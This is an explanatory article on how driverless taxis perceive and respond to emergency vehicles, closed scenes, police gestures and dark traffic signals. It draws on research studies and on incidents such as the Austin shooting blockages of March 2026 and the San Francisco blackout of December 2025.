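# Autonomous vehicles at emergency scenes, in disasters and during infrastructure outages

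## How a driverless taxi works and what an emergency demands of it

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers as part of a company's fleet. Its automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving from pickup to drop-off. Companies in the United States and China now run commercial robotaxi services in many cities. The cars handle ordinary traffic fairly well but have done worse in emergencies. They have blocked ambulances and fire engines, driven into floodwater and stopped in large numbers on public streets, most visibly during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. Police, fire and medical crews then had to deal with the cars as well as the emergency.

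### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars on 19 October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It aimed to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The October fleet numbered 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

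The number of cars in one city matters more to a fire chief than the national total. On 1 September, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymos in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles cars worked a much smaller area, about 310 square kilometres against 860 in San Francisco, so there were roughly three cars per square kilometre in Los Angeles and about 1.4 in San Francisco. Denver, where the service had just opened, had a few dozen cars.

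Tesla's numbers are harder to interpret because a registered car need not be in service. Texas's register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on 17 November 2026, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reports that by the end of November the register held 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat model without pedals or steering wheel, but riders had logged only 518 of them. On 2 December the Cybercab was running in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla also uses its Model Y as a robotaxi.

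A fleet total for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is hard to find, and reports focus more on where it operates. Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas, where it began serving the airport in September (Williams (2026), *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*), and in San Francisco, where it expanded from downtown to much of the city in early December (Maxwell (2026), *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*). Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, reported in November that it was also driving in that city with employees aboard, and CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* reported that it was driving in Atlanta without public riders.

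Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, but that count slightly overstates its reach. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) notes that the cities range from those where the cars are still testing to those with fully driverless paid rides, and that Baidu does not publish the size of the fleet. In May 2025, Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in 15 cities, according to Monika's *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides* (2025). In Wuhan, long its main proving ground, many cars stopped abnormally at the end of March, and the service was still returning to commercial operation in November 2026.

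### Through an ordinary junction

Suppose a robotaxi has to turn left at a junction with traffic lights. A van is coming the other way and a pedestrian stands at the kerb.

This section uses Waymo's car as its example because the company has published a fairly full account of its system. The account is also promotional, and outsiders cannot check much of it, but the general scheme is common in the field. AI Engineer (2025), reporting a talk from Waymo, divides the work of driving into perception (what is around the car now), prediction (what will be around it shortly) and planning (which turns, acceleration and steering to choose).

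The car carries several kinds of sensor because each has its own blind spots. Cameras register colour and text, so they supply the state of the traffic light. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture from the reflections. Radar measures speed, and it works through the heavy rain, fog or dust that defeats a camera, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains. There are also microphones on the outside. Waymo (2026) reports that these can often pick up a siren, and the direction it is travelling in, before the emergency vehicle comes into view. (Tesla's cars do without lidar, and whether cameras alone are enough is an old quarrel in the industry.)

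The car also uses a detailed map, made in advance, of lanes, stop lines and signals. Waymo treats the map as one more input alongside the sensors. It helps most in poor visibility and at complicated junctions, and it frees the onboard computer to focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. This approach depends on the street still resembling the map, or on the sensors clearly detecting that it no longer does.

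Perception software merges all this into a description of the scene, such as a van 40 metres away and approaching, a person at the kerb and a green light. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a neural network does the merging. The network produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which other programs can check, and "embeddings", long rows of numbers that carry details missing from the list. Waymo lets the network learn its representation in training instead of having engineers specify by hand what to record about the van, such as its type, its speed and whether a turn signal is on. Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo told Understanding AI, for its article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that no such list of variables is sufficient for good driving.

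Another network forecasts what the van and the pedestrian are likely to do in the next few seconds and proposes a trajectory for the car, which is a path with a speed at every point along it. If the network predicts that the van will hold its speed, it plans for the car to edge forward, wait and then turn. If the pedestrian steps out, the forecast and the trajectory both change. Before the car follows any trajectory, a separate validation layer checks it against the limits of physics and against traffic law, and can block it. Control software turns the approved trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking, and keeps correcting for differences between the planned path and the actual one. The whole cycle repeats many times before the car is through the junction.

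Most of this chain is learned from data. Waymo's engineers train large models on recorded driving and on simulated driving that rewards good actions and penalises bad ones, rather than writing out what a van looks like or how pedestrians behave at kerbs. They then compress the models so they can run in a car. The hand-written rules are mainly in the validation layer, though Waymo says that layer also uses learned techniques. Control is usually conventional engineering. Engineers also specify some behaviours directly. For example, Waymo designs its cars to treat a traffic light that is not working as a four-way stop, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

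A slower chain runs alongside the fast one. It uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to process the camera images and supply hints about what the scene means. Waymo, which trains its own model with Google's Gemini, gives two examples, both emergencies. In one, a police officer directs traffic by hand at a collision. In the other, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead while the lanes beside it remain clear, and the model's signal prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial reasoning, so the fast chain still controls the car.

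The burning vehicle shows why the system includes the slow model. A collision check would probably approve a trajectory straight past the flames, since nothing blocks the way. Another part of the system has to supply the reason to turn back. Emergencies often require the car to stay off a road that is physically open.

### The limits of the design, and what happens at them

The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, including places, speeds and weather. A robotaxi's ODD might include a city's mapped streets by day and night, in rain and light fog, but exclude snow and unpaved roads. A company can keep its cars in the depot when snow is forecast, but a power cut comes without such warning and can change the conditions on a street that is still inside the service area.

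SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a human must watch the road throughout. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its ODD and must handle its own failures there without a person to take over. A Waymo with an empty driver's seat is a Level 4 car.

An ADS usually responds to a failure by stopping the car. When it cannot continue a trip, it must reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. For example, a car whose lidar has failed might pull into a parking bay and stay there. It is debatable whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane has also reached that condition.

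Before a car gives up, it can use remote assistance, in which people at a distance respond to its requests or suggest a path while the car keeps doing the driving. For example, if a lorry is stopped in the lane and the software cannot determine whether it is parked or queuing, the car sends a request and a person replies that it can go round. Axios reports that at Waymo the operator never takes control, and the car typically proceeds once the advice arrives. Remote assistance requires a working connection and a person who is free to reply.

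Distribution shift, a term from machine learning, is a difference between the conditions a learned system was trained and tested on and those it meets in use. A model trained on thousands of dry and rainy streets may misjudge a street under half a metre of moving water because the surface still looks roughly like road. The shift can also come from a new combination of familiar objects, such as a fire engine stopped sideways across a junction with people walking in the lanes around it.

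Companies try to narrow the gap with simulation. Waymo argues that replaying recorded traffic is not enough because the other vehicles in a recording don't react to the car, so it builds simulations in which they do. This helps only with rare events that someone has thought to simulate or that the software happens to generate. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars that still kept running into situations they were not prepared for.

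### What the law asks of any driver

Legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers, and it gives them a few simple duties in an emergency. When an ambulance, fire engine or police car approaches with its siren and lights on, other drivers must give way. In most of the United States that means pulling over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, and stopping until it has passed. Drivers must follow the directions of a police officer controlling traffic, even if the officer waves them through a red light. They must keep out of any scene that the police or fire service has closed, whether with barriers, cones or an engine parked across the street. When a traffic light loses power and becomes a "dark signal", drivers in California and many other states must treat the junction as an all-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. Chinese law also puts an officer's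 directions above the signals and requires drivers to yield to emergency vehicles on a call.

In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, who heads the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to robotaxi companies that their cars must meet the same standard as human drivers when responding to police directions, 龙 reported in *美国监管机构警告：Robotaxi对公众构成“危险*.

These duties are difficult for an ADS because most of them suspend a rule that holds nearly all the rest of the time. Training and validation both push the car towards stopping at red lights, but stopping is wrong when an officer waves it through. A good record in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of how the car will perform in an emergency. Human drivers also get a lot of help that the handbook leaves out. A driver who has misread a gesture will see the officer glare, or hear a shout through the window, and try something else, but a driverless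 taxi has no driver to respond to these cues.

### Three kinds of event

Emergencies differ in what they change, and the difference decides which parts of the system come under strain.

In a local emergency, such as a house fire or a collision, the road, the signals and the phone network all still work, but a stretch of street is full of unusual objects and people who are not behaving like pedestrians. Only a few robotaxis come near it. Handling the scene depends mainly on the cars' perception and prediction. If those fall short, remote assistance has a fair chance of helping one or two cars that can't interpret the scene, though a single car in the wrong place can still hold up an ambulance.

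A disaster changes roads over a wide area. Floodwater covers lane markings, fire closes hillside roads, and an evacuation fills streets with traffic that moves in unusual patterns. The map becomes wrong in many places at once, and a car that turns back from one blocked street may find the next one blocked too. In a disaster, it matters more that the company learns early which districts to leave and gets its cars out.

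An outage can disable the traffic signals, the mobile network or the company's central systems, all of which driverless taxis rely on, while leaving the roads and the cars undamaged. The difficulty is that every car in the affected area meets the same problem within minutes and runs the same software, so the cars tend to respond in the same way. Engineers use the term correlated failure when many units fail together because they share software, services or circumstances. Human drivers also make mistakes in a blackout, but their mistakes vary, and they do not all need to call the same office for help. An outage can also cut a car off from remote assistance, its main fallback when its software cannot decide what to do.

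These kinds of emergency overlap, and a large earthquake would combine them all, with broken roads, no power, a jammed phone network and crews working at collapsed buildings. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, told Axios that the San Francisco blackout was "a preview of what will happen when there's an earthquake".

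## Detecting emergency vehicles and reading an emergency scene

In a local emergency, such as a collision or a house fire, a robotaxi often encounters the emergency vehicles before it reaches the scene. Its ADS has to detect an ambulance, estimate where it is heading and move out of its way. Nearer the scene, the ADS has to recognise that the street ahead is closed, respond to whoever is directing traffic and find another route. Researchers have measured the early steps in some detail, especially siren detection. Figures for the later steps are scarce, and most of the evidence comes from police officers and firefighters.

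### Locating a siren

Sound often gives the first warning because it carries round corners and past a lorry in the next lane. By 2017, Waymo was fitting its minivans with a siren-detection system it had designed itself (Waymo, 2017). *Detecting and Responding to Sirens* (Silver, Leigh and colleagues, 2021), a Waymo patent, describes a system in which microphones at several points on the car feed a model that determines whether a siren is present. Three more models then estimate the siren's bearing, distance and speed relative to the car.

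Each estimate is a spread of probabilities. In one example, the bearing model puts 70% on one quarter of the circle around the car and 10% on each of the other three. The software compares the estimates with the map, to find which road the siren could be on. It also compares them with the vehicles that the cameras, lidar and radar have already detected, in case one of those is the source. (A patent describes a design, and Waymo's present cars may work differently.)

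The bearing comes from small differences in arrival time. Suppose two microphones are a distance *d* apart and a distant siren lies at an angle θ to the line between them. The sound reaches the nearer microphone earlier by

Δt = d cos θ / c

where *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With microphones 2 metres apart, the largest possible difference is just under 6 milliseconds. One pair also leaves an awkward ambiguity. If the microphones sit on the left and right of the roof, a siren ahead and a siren at the mirror-image position behind produce exactly the same delay. More microphones, placed off that line, resolve it.

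The formula assumes that sound travels in a straight line to every microphone, but on a real car the bodywork blocks the direct path to some of them. Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, placed eight microphones around a full-size vehicle, spread over 4.9 metres. They burst balloons around it, used lidar to locate each balloon, and gave less weight to sounds that arrived through the vehicle's acoustic shadow. About a dozen bursts were enough to calibrate the array, which then tracked a moving sound source to within a few degrees of the direction measured by lidar.

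In *Enhancing Road Safety with AI-Powered System for Effective Detection and Localization*, Banchero, Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues (2025) tested a siren detector meant to warn human drivers. It analyses sound in four-second blocks, each starting one second after the last. On real recordings, it detected every siren (100% recall), and 92% of its alarms were genuine (92% precision). Some false alarms occurred because the block still contained the end of a siren that had already stopped. The mean error in the siren's direction was 10.3 degrees, about twice the 5.1 degrees in the laboratory but far less than the error of more than 35 degrees that earlier models trained on simulated sound had made on real recordings.

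The precision figure is probably higher than the system would achieve in service. Precision depends on how common sirens are in the test, and a taxi spends nearly all its time out of earshot of one, so a larger share of its alarms on an ordinary shift would be false. The bearing error is less serious. At 50 metres, an error of ten degrees puts the siren about 9 metres to one side of its true position. That could place an ambulance on the wrong carriageway of a wide road, though seldom on the wrong street, and the map helps to rule out positions where there is no road.

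Echoes can cause larger errors. When an ambulance is still round the corner, the echo of its siren off a building opposite may be stronger than the direct sound, and the software then places the siren on the wrong side of the car. Yuan, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *An auditory-visual cooperative perception method for honking vehicle localization*, blame echoes and background noise for the inaccuracy and short range of locating vehicles by sound alone. They studied car horns, but sirens also echo off buildings. To address the problem, they matched the sound to vehicles in a camera image, much as Silver and colleagues match a siren to objects the car has already detected.

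### Seeing the lights

Emergency crews sometimes drive with their lights on and their siren off, particularly at night, so microphones alone cannot reliably detect them. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find active blue lights instead of whole vehicles, because ambulances and police cars vary widely from town to town. Four fisheye cameras cover the full circle around the car, and the position of the light in the image gives its bearing. The team trained and tested the detector on 3,049 images of European emergency vehicles from YouTube videos. On the test images it had a recall of 94.1%, so it missed about one light in 17.

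In field tests, the system detected lights up to 70 metres away. An ambulance at 80 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about three seconds, which leaves little time to change lanes. A siren can be audible from several times as far. A detector that detects only blue lights would also miss many American fire engines, whose lights are red.

Flashing lights can also make a vehicle harder for a camera system to detect. An object detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores objects that score below a set threshold. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, the University of California, Irvine, and Fujitsu, measured how emergency lights affect this score. The researchers put red and blue flashing lights on a Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds through the front camera of a Tesla Model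 3, switching the lights on halfway through. The detectors scored the Civic above 0.9 until the lights came on. The scores then fluctuated, falling below 0.4 in three of the four detectors. One detector's score fell from 0.98 to 0.03 between two frames.

The cause was flare, light that scatters inside the lens and changes the vehicle's colours in the picture. In a further test, the confidence score rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, in step with the flashing, and it varied more in the dark. Tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next, did not make up for the lost detections. Feldman and colleagues then built a system that filters out flare and adds a detector trained on emergency lights. For two of the detectors, it raised the average score by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33, and it ran fast enough for use on the road.

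The study tested driver-assistance perception, not robotaxis. The footage came mainly from the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, and the detectors were widely used research models because the team had no access to Tesla's own. A robotaxi with lidar and radar can also use them to detect a solid object in its lane, so flare alone is less likely to make it hit one. Flare might still stop the software from recognising the object as a fire engine, which would affect how the car responds.

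Feldman and colleagues wanted to explain 16 crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles while running Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that requires a human to watch the road. Investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause. The team's results suggest that the technology also contributed, but cannot establish that it did. NHTSA told the researchers it knew of some assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to emergency flashing lights.

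### Approaching, passing or parked

A model can identify emergency vehicles more accurately from sound and video together than from either alone. In *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation*, John and Dabaja (2026) trained a small model to sort ten-second YouTube clips into ambulances, fire engines, police cars and ordinary road scenes. On 281 test clips, it was right 56.2% of the time with sound alone, 51.6% with video alone and 66.6% with both, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy improved most for ambulances, from 34.4% with either input alone to 63.9% with both. For fire engines, it was slightly lower with both than with sound alone.

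A robotaxi company should be able to do much better than these figures, because the training set had only about 2,500 clips and the video frames were 64 pixels square. The model's false alarms are still informative. With both inputs, it classed about a third of the ordinary road clips as some kind of emergency vehicle. A taxi that pulled over that often would itself be a hazard, so engineers can't just make the detector more sensitive until it misses nothing.

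After detecting an emergency vehicle, the ADS has to work out what the vehicle is doing. A car should pull over for an ambulance coming up behind it and can move off once the ambulance has passed, but pulling over for a fire engine parked across the road achieves nothing, because the engine may be there for hours. Banchero and colleagues built a system to detect from sound alone when a siren was passing close to the car, and it missed nearly a quarter of the passes in 31 real recordings. It correctly classified sirens as near, mid-range or far 82% of the time and did worst in the middle band, between 20 and 50 metres, where a driver would be choosing where to pull in.

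Emergency vehicles are hard to predict because they are allowed to break the rules that make other traffic predictable. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017) describes a case that went well. A Waymo car waiting at a red light stayed where it was when the light turned green, because an ambulance was approaching from the right. The correct prediction was that the ambulance would cross on red, which an ordinary van would almost never do.

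*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven learned models predict the way vehicles move in encounters with emergency vehicles. It simulated seven kinds of encounter, including an ambulance crossing a junction against a red light and one squeezing between two queues of cars. On average, none of the models did better than a baseline that assumes every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction. Junctions were the hardest cases, especially those with stop signs.

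This result is a clear example of distribution shift, since nobody had retrained the predictors on emergency traffic. It is weaker evidence about robotaxis, because the test ran research models on one short simulated episode of each kind, and a company with millions of recorded miles can collect real encounters to train on.

On 17 August 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, entered a San Francisco junction on a green light while carrying a passenger and collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. Cruise said the car had detected the siren and had identified the engine almost as soon as it came into view from behind the buildings. But the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light, which made its path harder to predict, and the car braked too late. California's motor vehicle department had Cruise halve its fleet while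 the department investigated.

### Choosing where to yield

According to Silver and colleagues, the car can change lane, pull on to the shoulder, slow down, wait at a junction where it has right of way, or carry on. A later Waymo patent document, *Autonomous Vehicle Driving Path Selection in the Presence of Emergency Vehicle Sounds* (2025), describes a way of choosing. The software maps where the siren might be and how fast it might be moving. It then simulates the routes an emergency vehicle could take from those places and changes the car's path if a simulated route comes close to it. The software doesn't need the emergency vehicle's exact location, because it can pick a path that avoids several possible routes at once.

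An autonomous taxi that follows the rule to stop for a siren can block the road if parked cars on both sides leave it no room to pull over. In April 2022, a Cruise car in San Francisco stopped in front of a fire engine that could not get around it. The Robot Report notes that a human driver would typically have backed up. The Cruise car stayed where it was for 25 seconds, until the driver of a garbage truck ran back and moved the truck. According to a filing with California's utilities regulator, the incident slowed the response to a fire and led to more damage and injury.

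Human drivers tend to judge their position by whether the ambulance can get through. If it can't, they reverse, put two wheels on the pavement or creep over the stop line, and most of these moves break a rule that an ADS normally has to follow. Waymo's 2025 document uses distance from the ambulance's likely route as the trigger. This is a reasonable proxy for leaving room, but it is not quite the same, and the difference matters most when the car is already in the way.

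### Recognising a closed street

At the scene, the sensors may detect cones, tape, flares, hoses, smoke, vehicles at odd angles and people walking in the road. Few of these have a definite meaning alone, so the ADS has to infer from them together that the street is closed, where the closure begins and whether it applies to a taxi.

Cones at an emergency scene can be hard for an autonomous vehicle to interpret. Roadworks crews follow a manual and set cones in a taper that leads drivers into the open lane. The first crew at a collision puts down whatever cones it has, wherever it has time to, and may leave a gap for the next ambulance. A planner that checks for free space treats a gap wide enough for a car as a lane. Tape is so thin that lidar detects very little of it, and smoke scatters the laser's light. Firefighters' movements are also hard for a model to predict, because they stand in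 traffic lanes with their backs to the cars and do not head for the kerb.

The Austin Chronicle reports testimony from Austin fire Battalion Chief Matt Holmes that a Waymo entered a fire scene in October 2025 and backed over a hose line. When water filled the hose, the car was stuck there. An empty hose is flat enough for a car to roll across, though drivers shouldn't. Under pressure it becomes a rigid obstacle, and a vehicle on top of it interferes with the crew's water supply. The important fact was that the crew was about to fill the hose, and its shape gave little sign of that.

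Police vehicles can close a road without cones. Potter describes an example from 6 November 2026 in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on the I-280 freeway while officers cleared debris. A Waymo approached the stopped cars and looked for a way past. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the Waymo moved back into line. The Waymo had detected a real opening, but most human drivers would have stayed in line because they would have guessed why the patrol cars had stopped there.

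Waymo's slower vision-language model is meant to make this kind of inference. Similar models have not done very well in public tests. Zhu and colleagues gave five of them 105 simulated videos of emergency encounters to classify as normal traffic, a near miss or a collision. The most accurate model identified no near misses or collisions, and none of the five identified cases in all three classes. The result applies only loosely here, because the task was to judge danger rather than recognise closures, and Waymo trains its own model for driving. Measured error rates for recognising tape, hoses or improvised cones are hard to find.

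### Following an officer's gestures

Gesture recognition software usually takes video of a person, reduces the body to a moving skeleton of joint positions and sorts the movement into categories such as "stop" or "go". The ADS must then determine whom the gesture is for. An officer in the middle of a junction may hold one palm up to the northbound cars while waving the eastbound ones through, and drivers in both groups can see both arms. The ADS must also determine whether the person has authority to direct traffic, because a bystander may make the same gestures.

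There is little public data for training and testing such software. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes a set of 21 videos, some filmed indoors, in which people imitate eight Chinese police gestures. *Gesture Matters* (2026) cites another set that records traffic-police gestures as three-dimensional body poses, and finds that real footage of pedestrians' gestures is also scarce. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) introduced two sets. In the first, a single actor gestures at a fixed camera. The second is more realistic, recorded by driving around a town while police directed traffic for a bicycle race, but the researchers released it without labels, so it can't be used directly to score a model. Even a high score on acted gestures in good light would be weak evidence that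 a model can interpret an officer signalling with a torch at night.

Companies have private data and may do much better. Waymo (2024) lists "real-time response to first responder hand signals and directions" among the capabilities it has developed with emergency officials. But Lieutenant William White of the Austin police testified that since July 2023 the department had noticed driverless cars struggling with human traffic control and "complying more with traffic signals" than with officers. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) also reports several instances in which cars disregarded an officer directing traffic.

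The two accounts can both be true. Waymo's cars may respond correctly to most gestures, and White was speaking of driverless cars in general and did not say how many had obeyed. But the failure he describes is what one would expect from cars trained on ordinary traffic.

### Leaving by another route

If the street ahead is closed, the car has to mark it as blocked, compute a new route and turn round. Rerouting is ordinary navigation once the car has correctly judged which streets are closed. The turn is harder because the car lies across the road for several seconds, in a place where emergency vehicles are more likely than usual to pass. A human driver who is midway through a U-turn and sees an ambulance coming will normally hurry to finish, but in Austin in March 2026 a Waymo stopped partway through the turn.

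### Austin, 1 March 2026

The shooting took place early on a Sunday morning near Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street in the city's nightlife district. It killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m., according to the Chronicle. Robert Luckritz, the chief of Austin-Travis County EMS, said the first crews arrived within 57 seconds (Natario, 2026, *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*).

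After the 6th Street shooting in Austin, someone nearby ordered a Waymo. According to the company's account in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, the car "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn" as it neared the pickup point, then "briefly yielded" when an ambulance appeared during the turn. Waymo gave a slightly different explanation in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, saying that the car made the U-turn to clear the way.

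EMS Commander Roger Patterson later testified that the car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the response began, which would be shortly after 2:05. The ambulance could not get past, so it turned round and took another route.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* reports that the Waymo inched forward as a police car pulled up behind it. An officer got out and talked to the company through the Waymo's speaker system. Natario reports that the officer told the operator there was an active shooter. The officer then got in and drove the car into a parking garage, within a minute and a half of arriving, according to Route Fifty's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance*. The first reports left it unclear who had moved the car, but Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) confirms that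 it was the officer, not Waymo's remote staff. Estimates of the whole delay range from just over a minute to "a few minutes".

By Waymo's own account, the car detected the blockage, correctly chose to leave, then detected the ambulance and yielded. Even perfect detection would not have kept the street clear, because the car yielded by stopping. That rule assumes that a stopped car is out of the way, which is true of one at the kerb, parallel to the traffic. This car stopped halfway through a U-turn and occupied the width of the street, so it was waiting for an ambulance that could not pass until the car moved. Completing the turn, or rolling forward into the garage that the officer used, would have cleared the road. To choose either, the planner would have had to compare how much room each option left for the ambulance.

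A second blockage became widely known only when officials testified to a city council committee on 29 April. Minutes after the first blockage, the fire department had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. Firefighters then found four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026) also lists a report of as many as five. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on southbound. Holmes told the committee that the traffic light went through several cycles and the cars did not follow the crews' signals. The cars moved only after responders had contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

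If the cars had simply been obeying the signal over the officers, as White described, they should have moved when the light turned green. Perhaps their software had classified the road ahead as blocked, or was yielding to the ambulances behind, but Waymo gave its detailed account to officials in confidence, so outsiders can't tell. Several cars with the same software reached the same junction and got stuck in the same way, and each made the queue worse for the ambulances.

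None of the cars should have been so close, because Austin expects robotaxi companies to set an emergency geofence, an area their cars must keep out of, with a radius of about 1,000 feet (300 metres) around a major scene. Patterson testified that the geofence on 1 March was "significantly smaller". Council Member Paige Ellis told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo set its geofence about half an hour after the dispatchers' warning. Waymo replied that it had placed initial zones as soon as it learned of the incident from the city, and expanded them as the scale became clear. The two accounts could both be true if Waymo set a small zone first and a large one later. Until a zone covered their location, the cars had to rely on their own reading of the scene.

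In early March, the ambulance service's spokesperson, Captain Christa Stedman, told Axios that the car in the video "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance" but did not significantly affect patient care. Luckritz said at the time that he did not believe it had affected patient outcomes. That is plausible, since other crews had reached the victims early on and the diverted ambulance had another route. At the April meeting, officials repeated that the Nueces Street blockage had not affected care, but Holmes also described ambulances queuing behind a group of cars for several minutes. The public accounts include no finding on whether this second blockage affected patients.

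Council Member Zo Qadri told the meeting that it was "not a one-off incident". NHTSA came to a similar conclusion about the industry in its July letter, describing a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

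## Dark traffic signals and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymos had to cross junctions where the signals were dark. The Austin shooting had closed only a few blocks, and the traffic lights there kept working. To treat a dark junction as an all-way stop, a car has to confirm that the signal is dark, then take its turn among drivers who may not wait for theirs.

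### Deciding that a signal is dark

A dark traffic signal may be hard for a camera to see at night, so autonomous vehicles usually start from a map that stores the position of every signal head (the housing that holds the lamps) and the lanes it controls. As the car approaches, the software calculates where the head should appear in the camera image and checks that spot for a red, amber or green lamp.

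If an autonomous vehicle finds no lit signal where its map shows one, a power failure is only one possible explanation. A lorry may be blocking the camera's view, which lidar can often confirm. Low sun may have washed out the colours. A signal flashing red, which drivers must treat as a stop sign, looks dark in any frame the camera takes between flashes. The city may also have moved the signal since the company last updated the map.

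How likely each explanation is depends partly on what is happening in the rest of the city. Let *p* be the share of signals that are dark, and *m* the chance that the camera misses a lamp that is lit. If a dark signal always appears unlit, the probability that a signal with no visible lamp really is dark is

p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

If, to use invented figures, one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day and the camera misses one lit lamp in 1,000, then a signal that looks dark to the camera has about a 9% chance of being dark. The car has most likely missed a working light. In a blackout that has put out half the signals, the same camera image means about a 99.9% chance that the signal is dark.

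Most junctions have several signal heads, and a second unlit head would raise the ordinary-day figure from 9% to about 99% if the camera's misses were independent. The misses are not fully independent, because sun glare that hides one head tends to hide its neighbour. The software could also use unlit street lamps, a dark signal at the previous junction, or cross traffic that stops and then goes as further evidence of an outage.

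Mistaking a working red light for a dark signal is much more dangerous than the reverse, which makes the car wait too long. The car would stop, then pull out in front of drivers who have a green light and no reason to slow down. The ADS should therefore require high confidence that the signal is dark before it proceeds.

When Waymo's cars are unsure, they can also send remote assistance a confirmation request to check whether the planned action is right. In a filing of 30 January 2026 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that its cars may send one before crossing a junction with dark signals. The car then stays where it is until a person answers, which usually happens promptly. This design is sensible for a single failed light but works less well when hundreds of cars send requests at once.

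### Taking turns in gridlock

At an all-way stop, the first driver to reach the line goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left gives way to the one on the right. The rule works well where two small streets cross, but at the crossing of two four-lane streets, eight drivers can be at the front of their lanes at once, and none of them has seen the full order of arrival. In heavy traffic, people follow the car in front through without stopping, or enter the junction when there is no room to leave it. An ADS that waits for its proper turn may wait a long time. If it edges forward to claim a gap, as people do, it has to predict which drivers will let it in.

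When traffic signals are dark, drivers settle much of who goes first with a glance or a wave. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes driving as a social activity in which drivers improvise an order when the lights fail. A robotaxi has no driver to wave, and other drivers can judge what it will do only from how it moves. An expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* expected robotaxis to hesitate when several meet, because each applies fixed rules and none can make eye contact.

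In pictures from the blackout, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's software and remote staff handle each car separately, because the car that needs to move first may have no problem of its own.

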